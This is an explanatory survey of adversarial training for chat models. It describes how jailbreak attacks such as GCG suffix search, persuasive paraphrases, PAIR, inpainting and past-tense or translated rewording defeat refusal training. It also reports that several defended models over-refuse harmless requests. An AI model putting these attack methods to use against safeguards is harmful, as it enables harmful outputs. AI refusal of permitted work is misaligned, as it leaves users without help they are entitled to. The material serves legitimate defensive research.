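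## Training chat models against searched prompts

Token substitution has reappeared in attacks on chat models. The attacker adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens in the string until the model complies. Developers have trained chat models on such prompts. Much as with classifiers, this protects well against the attack used in training but much less against prompts made in other ways.

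### Searching for tokens that make a model comply

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs a target string $t$, the opening words of an answer that complies. It then searches for a suffix to the harmful request that lowers

$$L_{\text{GCG}}(x)=-\log p_\theta(t\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $p_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model begins its answer with $t$. At each step, the attack uses the gradient of this loss to shortlist token swaps, tries them on the model and keeps the best.

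A word-substitution attack has to preserve the meaning of a text, but GCG does not, and its suffixes usually read as gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix has about $10^{47}$ possible versions. Mislabelled training examples stop being a problem, because a harmful request followed by gibberish is still harmful and refusing is still right.

The perturbation set therefore also has no natural limit. For this reason, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) treats attacks on chat models as a different problem from small changes that preserve meaning.

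The attacks in this section fall into five families, according to what they change in a prompt.

| What changes | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A searched string of tokens is added | GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA, UAT, BEAST |
| The request is reworded | PAP (persuasive paraphrase); PAIR and TAP (another language model rewrites it repeatedly) |
| A longer text surrounds the request | Templates written by people; AutoDAN, which evolves them |
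| Random small alterations | Best-of-N |
| Nothing | Direct request |

Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder for a chat model than for a classifier, because there is no correct label to compare the output with. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to classify whether an answer carries out the harmful request or clearly tries to. Its labels matched human judgements on 93.2% of a test set, compared with 69.9% for an older method that mainly detects refusals. They also found that, under the older kind of measure, the number of tokens a model may generate could change success rates by up to 30%. Success rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

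### R2D2's pool of attacked prompts

The first attempts at adversarial training for chat models were discouraging. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Jain and colleagues (2023) thought attacks such as GCG took too much compute to run during training. They used a fixed set of harmful prompts instead, so the attack did not adapt as the model changed, and their results were negative. This method is offline augmentation, which had also done worse than online augmentation for classifiers.

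Mazeika and colleagues designed R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) to make online training affordable. GCG took about 20 minutes to attack a single request to a model with seven billion parameters. R2D2 avoids starting each search from scratch by keeping a pool of partly optimised prompts:

1. Fill the pool with 180 prompts, each with its own target string.
2. Draw eight prompts at random and run five GCG steps on each, against the current model.
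3. Update the model on the eight improved prompts and on a batch of ordinary conversations.
4. Keep the improved prompts in the pool, so that the next search on them continues from there.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, which keeps the prompts varied.

R2D2's training ran for 500 updates. An average prompt gets about 11 search steps between resets, so each update takes little compute, but the search can build up over many updates. Attacking eight prompts from scratch at each of the 500 updates would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2's actual training run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

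The update in step 3 combines three losses. Two of them apply to the attacked prompts:

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)$$

Here $r$ is a fixed refusal. $L_{\text{away}}$ opposes GCG by making the target string less likely. If the model gives that string a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.3. At 0.1 it is about 0.11, and it approaches zero as the probability does, so the term has little effect once the model has learned to avoid the string. The corresponding term in CAT, which perturbs embeddings, can fall without limit, so it needs a cut-off.

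With $L_{\text{away}}$ alone, a model could learn to avoid one opening and still comply using different wording, so $L_{\text{toward}}$ trains it towards a replacement response. The third loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which is meant to keep the model useful.

### What R2D2 protected against

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral-7B, using the code that had produced the chat model Zephyr-7B, so Zephyr is the natural comparison. They report that GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, previously the models most robust to GCG. The table uses their full results on HarmBench's text requests, where the GCG figures differ slightly. In the stochastic few-shot attack, another language model writes new prompts after seeing earlier successful ones.

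| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (the training attack) | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| PEZ | 62.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| UAT | 62.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
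| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack. It protected best against other attacks that search for a string of tokens, which differ from GCG mainly in their search method, but only weakly against attacks that write or reword prompts in natural language. TAP, one of these natural-language attacks, still succeeded on 60.8% of requests, so the worst-over-attacks success rate must have been at least that high. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include "multiple diverse attacks" before robustness generalises.

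Llama 2's developers had trained it over several rounds on prompts written by people trying to break it. It resisted PAIR and TAP much better than R2D2 did, but it resisted GCG much less well.

Zephyr is a weak baseline, though, because its developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers. It complied with 83% of HarmBench's standard requests when they were unaltered, compared with 1% for R2D2's model. Much of the fall in the table may therefore come from learning to refuse harmful requests at all. A fairer comparison would be with the same model trained to refuse unaltered requests.

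HarmBench also has 100 contextual requests, which come with a passage of background text. On these, adding a suffix designed to make R2D2's model comply made it refuse more often. It complied with 48% of the unaltered requests, 21% of those with a GCG suffix and none of those with a UAT suffix. Zephyr's compliance changed much less, from 86% on the unaltered requests to 90% with GCG suffixes and 77% with UAT suffixes.

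The simplest explanation is that the model trained with R2D2 had learned to refuse whenever it saw a string of odd tokens. That would be the chat-model version of recognising the attack rather than ignoring the change, and it would explain why protection carried over so well to other token searches and so poorly to fluent prompts. Adding similar strings to harmless requests would test this, since the model should start refusing those too if the explanation is right.

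### Models with opposite weaknesses

Dékány and colleagues later retested R2D2 alongside a model trained on PAP's persuasive paraphrases. They used 40 HarmBench requests and seven attacks, including the direct request. The table gives attack success rates for Zephyr-7B and versions of it trained by other methods. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | TAP | Human templates | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
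|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| PAP | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Latent, KL version | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Latent, SFT version | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |

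No GCG attacks succeeded against the GCG-trained model, but 65% of the paraphrases did. Against the PAP-trained model, 2.5% of the paraphrases and 55% of the GCG attacks succeeded. For each model, 77.5% of the requests had at least one attack that succeeded. Someone who tested either model only with the attack used to train it would have thought it almost secure.

With 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 percentage points. The gaps between 0 and 55% and between 2.5% and 65% are far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of models on the worst-over-attacks rate is less certain. R2D2's 77.5% and CAT's 70% differ by only three requests, and a version of CAT that Dékány and colleagues retrained had a rate of 67.5%.

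The PAP-trained model was also more likely to comply with a plain request (17.5%) than with a persuasive paraphrase (2.5%), just as R2D2's model had been more likely to comply without a suffix than with one. Dékány and colleagues found the same weakness when they varied the mixture in their own method, and attributed it to too few plain harmful requests in the training data. This looks simple to correct, since plain requests are easy to generate.

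These results for R2D2 reverse the order in HarmBench, where PAIR and TAP were among the most successful attacks on the model and PAP was much less successful. The attacks had different strengths in the two tests (PAP succeeded on 32.9% of requests to the untrained Zephyr in one and 87.5% in the other), but this can't explain the change for PAIR, which was stronger against Zephyr in the later test and much weaker against R2D2. Both studies found that the GCG-trained model resists GCG but remains vulnerable to at least one attack that rewords the request, though which attack succeeds seems to depend on how the researchers run them.

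Dékány and colleagues found similar gaps on newer and larger models. PAP training on Llama-3-8B lowered PAP's success rate from 45% to 2.5%, but GCG's rose from 47.5% to 52.5%. On Qwen2.5-32B, the same training lowered PAP's success rate from 60% to 35% but raised AutoDAN's from 17.5% to 55% and GCG's from 70% to 80%. At least one attack succeeded on every request, both before and after the training. CAT did better on that model, but at least one attack still succeeded on 82.5% of requests, and on Qwen2.5-14B the figure was 92.5%.

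### Refusing harmless requests

A chat model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so robustness figures need to be read alongside a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The last column of the table above comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to expose over-refusal.

R2D2's model answered 84 of the 250 XSTest questions, while Zephyr without adversarial training answered 247. R2D2's model also answered only 30% of an easier set of 40 simple, harmless questions phrased like HarmBench's requests. CAT's model answered 97.5% of the easier set but only about half of XSTest, so a developer who tested it only on the easier set would have missed how often it refuses harmless questions.

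Mazeika and colleagues concluded from MT-Bench results that R2D2 preserves general performance. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for the standard chat version of Mistral-7B. But a model can do reasonably well on MT-Bench and still refuse any question that resembles a harmful one.

The latent-training results partly support the view that making a model more robust also makes it over-refuse. The KL version, which keeps the model's outputs on ordinary requests close to those of the original model, answered 93.2% of the harmless requests but resisted almost nothing when all the attacks were combined. The SFT version, which trains the model on ordinary answers, had the lowest worst-over-attacks rate in the table but answered only 38.4% of the harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues found latent training hard to tune on Zephyr because any gain in robustness noticeably reduced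 compliance with harmless requests.

But the loss of helpfulness can vary at the same level of robustness. R2D2 and PAP training had the same worst-over-attacks rate, yet the PAP-trained model answered 94% of the harmless requests, compared with R2D2's 33.6%. A persuasive paraphrase is written in ordinary language, so a model that learns to refuse it may have to rely more on what is being requested. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack used in training, because R2D2 started from a base model and the PAP-trained model started from the finished Zephyr.

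XSTest scores also vary with how a study measures them. Dékány and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the requests before adversarial training, while Hu and colleagues report 66% for the same model. In the second study, CAT lowered the score to 46.4% and latent training lowered it to 44.4%. Both studies found a substantial loss, but the sizes of the losses can't be compared.

### How transfer depends on model size

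*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* changes one thing at a time, whereas the studies of R2D2 and PAP training compare attacks that differ in many ways. Its adversarially trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models are classifiers, not chat models, but its main attack is GCG with a ten-token suffix. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, so the experiments can also test whether size affects transfer.

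Besides GCG, the study uses two other suffix attacks. The random-token attack tries strings of random tokens until one works. BEAST builds a suffix token by token, keeping several of the best candidates at each step. It was weaker than GCG in this study.

| Training attack | Test attack | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Protection carries over | Protection carries over |
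| GCG | BEAST | Protection carries over | Protection carries over |
| Random tokens | GCG | Success falls from above 95% to below 75% | Little benefit |
| GCG suffix | GCG string placed 90% of the way through | Slow improvement, or none after a while | Most protection carries over |
| GCG suffix | GCG string placed at the start | No reliable protection | No reliable protection |

The training still protected models when the search was twice as long or was replaced with a weaker one. This agrees with Ivgi and Berant's results for online training. Training on a weak attack helped less against a strong one, and in that case small models gained more than large ones.

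The researchers suspect that small models learn simple cues. A small model that GCG fools almost every time can improve just by learning that strange strings may appear at the end of a text. Large models start out less vulnerable, so learning this helps them little, and they need examples from a stronger attack to improve further. This explanation fits the success rates, but the rates don't show what the models learned, and the experiment covers only the Pythia models.

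Large models did better than small ones when the position of the string changed slightly. In the Pythia spam test, they kept most of their protection when GCG placed its string 90% of the way through the text, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. The difference also depends on the task. All the Qwen2.5 models transferred their protection on spam, but the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, failed to do so on the harder task of choosing the less harmful of two conversations.

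No model reliably resisted a string at the start of the text, even though the search and the kind of string were the same as in training. However, the researchers ran this test with only one random seed because it took so much computation.

The models' left-to-right processing may explain the failure. A suffix can't change the vectors of the tokens before it, so a classifier can learn to rely on those vectors and give little weight to the last few tokens. That strategy doesn't work when the string is at the start, because it can then influence the vector of every token that follows. If this is right, training on more suffixes would not help, but training with strings in different positions might.

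Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a model family. *Scaling Trends* likewise found that larger models were not consistently more robust before adversarial training.

The attacker had the advantage at every model size studied. When the developer doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate with less than twice the computation. The attacker's advantage was larger when the test used an attack or string position that the training had not covered. It shrank as models got larger, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if this continues, though that extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

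### Requests reworded in the past tense or another language

Some successful attacks need no search. Hu and colleagues' examples of past-tense and translated requests come from two earlier studies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed that putting a harmful request into the past tense could defeat refusal training, in which a model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests. Yong and colleagues (2023) found that translating a request into a language with little training data could also defeat it. A model may refuse an optimised GCG prompt and still answer the same request in one of these forms.

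These failures show how narrow the learned refusals can be. An attacker can change the tense of a verb without gradients, access to the model's parameters or thousands of attempts. A filter that looks for strings of odd tokens would also let the reworded request through.

Hu and colleagues call a prompt model-specific if it works on one model but would rarely lead to a harmful answer in ordinary text, and data-specific if harmful answers would naturally follow it. Most GCG prompts are model-specific. Because developers train their models on much of the same text, a data-specific prompt is likely to work on several models.

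Attacks made against Llama-3-8B were tried on five other models, two of which had been trained to resist attacks. Prompts from inpainting, the method that writes a natural prompt to fit a given harmful answer, transferred much better than those from GCG or Best-of-N and were more varied. If past-tense and translated requests also transfer well, as Hu and colleagues argue, a developer can't expect them to stop working just because a new model has different parameters.

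In their 2026 tests of latent training on Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 9% of requests, PAIR on 15% and Best-of-N on none, but inpainting succeeded on 94%. With circuit breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content towards refusal, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests and inpainting on 92%. On Qwen2.5-14B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 92% to 9%, but inpainting's only from 99% to 92%.

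## Training against a wider range of attacks

A chat model trained on either GCG suffixes or persuasive paraphrases resists the attack it was trained on but may not resist the other. The obvious remedy is to train on both. This also tests whether learning to resist one attack interferes with resisting the other, or whether the single-attack models just lacked examples of the other attack.

### Perturbing the embeddings of paraphrases

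Dékány and colleagues combined persuasive paraphrases with CAT's embedding perturbations in two ways, called DualAT and MixAT. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a harmful request $x$, and $e(x)$ its sequence of embeddings, the perturbation sets are

$$S_{\text{DualAT}}(x)=\{e(x'):x'\in R(x)\}\;\cup\;\{e(x)+\delta:\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{e(x')+\delta:x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

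Each DualAT batch contains either unperturbed paraphrases or plain requests with perturbed embeddings. By default, MixAT perturbs the embeddings of paraphrases in about half of its batches and those of plain requests in the rest, so its training also covers the ball around the original request's embedding.

To simplify, suppose a request is at 0 on a line, its paraphrase is at 10 and the radius is 1. DualAT trains on −1 to 1 and on the single point 10. MixAT trains on −1 to 1 and on 9 to 11, so it also covers a slightly different paraphrase at 10.5. A larger ball around the original request could not replace the ball around the paraphrase, because a paraphrase usually has a different number of tokens.

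The table shows attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests for versions of Zephyr-7B. Dékány and colleagues retrained the CAT model themselves. The last column gives the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human templates | At least one of seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
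| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

DualAT resisted paraphrases as well as the model trained only on paraphrases did, and it resisted GCG about as well as CAT did. Training on both kinds of perturbation therefore doesn't seem to weaken the defence against either, and the single-attack models' weaknesses seem to come from what their training left out. MixAT stopped PAIR completely, which training on either kind of perturbation alone, or alternating between them, did not.

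The paper gives MixAT's worst-over-attacks rate as 12.5% in the text but 15.0% in the main table. The lower figure matches the result of a test that leaves out the human-written templates, which probably explains the difference.

MixAT's lead over DualAT depends on how much of the training uses paraphrases. When Dékány and colleagues varied that share from 10% to 90%, DualAT's worst-over-attacks rate ranged from 15.0% to 72.5%, and MixAT's from 5.0% to 22.5%. DualAT at its best setting matched MixAT at its default, so MixAT's clearer advantage is that it works at almost any setting.

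They suggest this is because perturbed paraphrases cover more of the space of possible attacks. As evidence, they show that a perturbed paraphrase was less similar to the original request than an unperturbed paraphrase or a perturbed request was. That comparison used six versions of one request, so the attack results are much better evidence.

### Larger models, compliance and cost

Dékány and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models. The middle columns show the share of the 40 requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

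| Model | No adversarial training | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | MixAT with GCG examples | Harmless requests answered after MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | not tested | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 52.5% | not tested | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 40.4% |
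| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | not tested | 47.2% |

MixAT had the lowest attack success rate on every model when no GCG examples were added, but the gains varied. On Mistral-7B, GCG still succeeded on 40% of requests and PAIR on 25%.

The models also became much less helpful. All five answered at least 94% of the harmless requests before adversarial training, but only 40% to 59% after MixAT. Training on paraphrases alone reduced helpfulness far less, and Qwen2.5-32B still answered 92% of the harmless requests, but for every harmful request, at least one attack succeeded. Some of MixAT's robustness probably comes from the models refusing anything that looks suspicious.

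Compliance is also hard to measure precisely. Dékány and colleagues trained MixAT on Zephyr three times with different random seeds, and the three models answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests. The worst-over-attacks rate was 12.5% for all three. A difference in compliance of about ten points between single training runs therefore means little.

The attacks are random too. When Dékány and colleagues ran five attacks three times against the same CAT model, the worst-over-attacks rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. For MixAT it was 12.5%, 17.5% and 15.0%. Depending on the run, CAT could look almost twice as vulnerable, but even its lowest rate was more than twice MixAT's highest.

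MixAT also did better than CAT on a larger test of 240 HarmBench requests, which left out GCG and the human templates. At least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests to MixAT and 56.2% of requests to CAT. But MixAT did worse than CAT against I-FSJ, a different unseen attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. I-FSJ succeeded on 8% of requests to the MixAT version of Llama-3-8B and none to the CAT version.

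Training MixAT on Zephyr cost an estimated $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT was cheaper than CAT because it made two passes through the data instead of five. The shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness, since CAT on the same schedule had a worst-over-attacks rate of 75%. Adding GCG examples raised the cost to about $80, although they made up only a tenth of the mixture and each search ran for 100 steps instead of the 500 used in testing.

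### Generating the examples once

The gain from a wider perturbation set could disappear if the examples go out of date during training. Dékány and colleagues tested this by generating all of MixAT's adversarial examples against the original model before training began. The worst-over-attacks rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. (The paper's text gives the changes as 12.5% to 25% and 25% to 52.5%.)

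This agrees with the comparisons of offline and online augmentation for classifiers. A separate language model writes the paraphrases, so the perturbation added to them is probably the part that goes out of date. On Zephyr, the change is only four requests out of 40. On Llama-3-8B it is much larger, but the model trained on fixed examples also answered more harmless requests (56% compared with 40%), so it may have been less likely to refuse in general, as well as less robust to new attacks.

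### Sampling prompts from a distribution

MixAT takes its paraphrases from a set of 40 persuasion strategies. Hu and colleagues instead try to sample from all the prompts that could naturally lead to a harmful answer. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing parts of a text in any order. This lets it start from a fixed answer and write the prompt that comes before it. An ordinary language model can't easily do this because it writes from left to right.

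For an answer that begins "Sure, here is how to open the lock", for instance, it might produce a direct question, a message from someone whose key has snapped, or a line from a locksmith's training course. DAT's training data come from this process:

1. Take a harmful request from HarmBench's training set, along with an answer that complies with it.
2. Have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for that answer.
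3. Try the prompts on the model that is to be trained, and score how harmful its answers are.
4. Keep the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, or 1,600 in total.

DAT then applies CAT's embedding perturbations to these prompts. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta}L_{\text{adv}}\big(e(x)+\delta,\,y,\,r\big)\right]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

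Here $y$ is a harmful answer, $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts $x$ given $y$, and $r$ is a refusal. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the model being trained becomes less likely to give $y$ and more likely to give $r$. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps that model's outputs on ordinary requests close to what they were before training.

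Hu and colleagues compared DAT with earlier methods on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the models answered. The last attack column covers GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, inpainting and repeated plain requests.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | At least one of five | Harmless requests answered |
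|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| | Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| | Circuit breaking | 3% | 9% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92% | 45% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| | CAT | 9% | 14% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
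| | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT had by far the lowest worst-over-attacks rate on both models. It was no more likely than CAT to refuse harmless requests on Llama, though somewhat more likely on Qwen. (Circuit breaking's score on harmless requests isn't comparable, because its training data included XSTest.)

DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from inpainting, the method Hu and colleagues also used to produce DAT's training prompts. On Llama, the other four attacks succeeded against MixAT on 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of requests, so at least one of them succeeded on at most 10%. Against DAT, GCG alone succeeded on 8%. On Qwen, at least one of the four attacks succeeded on between 5% and 8% of requests for either method. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DAT resists unseen attacks better than MixAT.

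### What the bound assumes

Hu and colleagues justify DAT with the theorem introduced earlier. If the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$, and the total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a harmful answer is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over answers, then the average worst-case losses on real and generated prompts differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the difference is at most 1. The bound holds because, for any one answer, changing the distribution of prompts changes the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance, and averaging over answers gives $2M\varepsilon$.

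The theorem is correct, but its assumptions don't match the training very well, because keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution drastically. If the diffusion model reproduced the real distribution perfectly and the filter kept exactly the most effective 1.6% of prompts, the total variation distance between the real and filtered distributions would be $1-0.016=0.984$, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

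The filter nevertheless helps. As described earlier, training on the 16 least effective prompts gave much weaker protection. So DAT seems to work because it concentrates on prompts that succeed, whereas under the theorem it should work because the prompts are representative. Training on 16 prompts drawn at random would have tested the theorem more directly.

The requirement for a bounded loss is also awkward. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss can enforce it, but they removed CAT's cut-offs from their own training because this improved robustness.

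Even if the training matched the theorem exactly, the bound would limit only the difference in average loss, so a small $\varepsilon$ would not protect against attackers who look for prompts the diffusion model misses. Suppose that translations into one rare language make up 1% of the real prompts for each harmful answer, and that the diffusion model never writes them but is otherwise perfect. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and with $M=5$ the average losses differ by at most 0.1, yet the trained model might comply with every harmful request in that language.

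### Whether a longer list is still a fixed list

Hu and colleagues' results are also the best available test of MixAT against an attack its developers had not considered. They tested the models Dékány and colleagues had published. In the original tests, at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 15% of requests to the Llama model and 5% of requests to the Qwen model. In Hu and colleagues' tests, which included inpainting, the figures were 77% and 75%. The two studies used different requests and judges, but inpainting must account for nearly all of the increase, since the other four attacks Hu and colleagues tried rarely succeeded.

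The number of attempts doesn't explain inpainting's success either. Hu and colleagues gave the attack 1,024 prompts, but Best-of-N and repeating the plain request had 1,000 attempts each. Against the MixAT version of Llama, Best-of-N succeeded on 2% of requests and plain repetition on 1%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails because it trains on attacks that are specific to one model, such as GCG. This fits the GCG examples, but they are a small part of the mixture. Most of MixAT's adversarial prompts are fluent paraphrases that a separate language model writes without reference to the model under attack. A simpler explanation is that persuasive paraphrases are one style of natural language and inpainting finds prompts in other styles.

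So a longer list is still a fixed list. If $A$ is the set of training attacks, and $S_a(x)$ is the perturbation set of attack $a$, training can at best lower the maximum loss over

$$\bigcup_{a\in A} S_a(x)$$

Adding an attack enlarges this set, and the protection may extend beyond it, as MixAT's did to PAIR and TAP. But low success rates on a suite of attacks don't show how far the protection extends. DAT replaces the list of attacks with a sampler, which can produce more varied prompts than a handful of attacks. But the sampler is also fixed, and DAT chooses its 1,600 prompts once, before training starts.

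A developer could also train a model to keep adding attacks to the list automatically. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write attacks. The model improved at attacks for both familiar goals and goals it had not seen in training. The study did not train a defender on these attacks, so it remains an open question whether learned attacks produce wider robustness than hand-picked ones.

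### Good transfer from a single kind of prompt

One recent result seems to contradict the need for variety. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defence trained on 15 plain harmful requests, with no attacks among them, resisted nine kinds of harmful prompt about as well as one trained on a mixture.

AttentionSwitch leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that each combine information from different tokens. AttentionSwitch learns which 20% of the heads to adjust and multiplies the output of each by

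$$\alpha=\exp\left[\lambda\tanh\left(\frac{\tilde q\cdot w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\right)\right]$$

Here $\tilde q$ is a normalised vector that the head computes for the current token, $d$ is its length, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. With $\lambda=\ln 5$, the factor lies between one fifth and five, so AttentionSwitch can turn each head down or up depending on the prompt. It learns to make the model refuse harmful prompts, using refusals in the model's own style, and to leave its answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

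Obidov and colleagues tested it on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the table gives the averages. Rejection was measured on 2,115 harmful prompts per model, and the last column uses XSTest.

| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG prompts | 97.2% | 11.4% |
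| Five of each | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Without any defence, the same models refused 8.6% of the harmless requests on average, so AttentionSwitch didn't achieve these results by refusing everything. After ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed examples, the models rejected 96.1% of the harmful prompts, but they did so by refusing broadly, and they gave helpful answers to only about a quarter of a separate set of harmless instructions.

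The rejection rates are less impressive than they look, because the undefended models already rejected 71% of the harmful prompts. Six of the nine kinds of prompt come from attacks that search for a string of tokens, such as GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ. The other three are plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and prompts from PAIR. The suite doesn't include inpainting, Best-of-N or persuasive paraphrases. An average over this suite therefore mostly measures resistance to token strings, and it doesn't show how often at least one attack would succeed, which is all an attacker needs.

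The training examples did affect some individual results. On DeepSeek-7B, the defence rejected 98.3% of PAIR prompts after training on human-written jailbreaks, but 84.7% after training on plain requests and 83.4% after training on GCG. Natural-language jailbreaks gave better protection against a natural-language attack. Mixing the examples didn't always help. On the same model, the defence trained on five of each kind rejected 72.8% of human-written jailbreaks, while the one trained only on plain requests rejected 93.2%. Five of each may be too few, since the defence trained on 20 of each rejected 98.7%.

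Most of these prompts also don't seem to have been adapted to the defence. Obidov and colleagues ran a separate test in which GCG and PAIR attacked the defended models directly. The undefended models' results are identical in this test and the main one, which suggests that the main test reused prompts written for those models. The table shows average rejection rates for the version trained on plain requests.

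| Attack | No defence | Defended, main test | Defended, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

Adapting the attacks roughly tripled PAIR's success rate, from about 6% to 18%, and more than doubled GCG's. The defence did worst on DeepSeek-7B, where each attack succeeded on about 28% of requests. Although it had seen no attacks in training, the defence still blocked many of the adaptive attacks and did better than two other defences that adjust a model's internal workings.

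This is evidence against the idea that a model must train on many attacks to resist them. AttentionSwitch may work because the models can already refuse, and it only has to make them do so more readily. It also trains only about ten thousand parameters, which leaves little room to memorise the features of one attack. Obidov and colleagues didn't test either explanation against alternatives. A direct comparison would use inpainting, the attack that exposed MixAT's weakness, to search for prompts against a model defended by AttentionSwitch.
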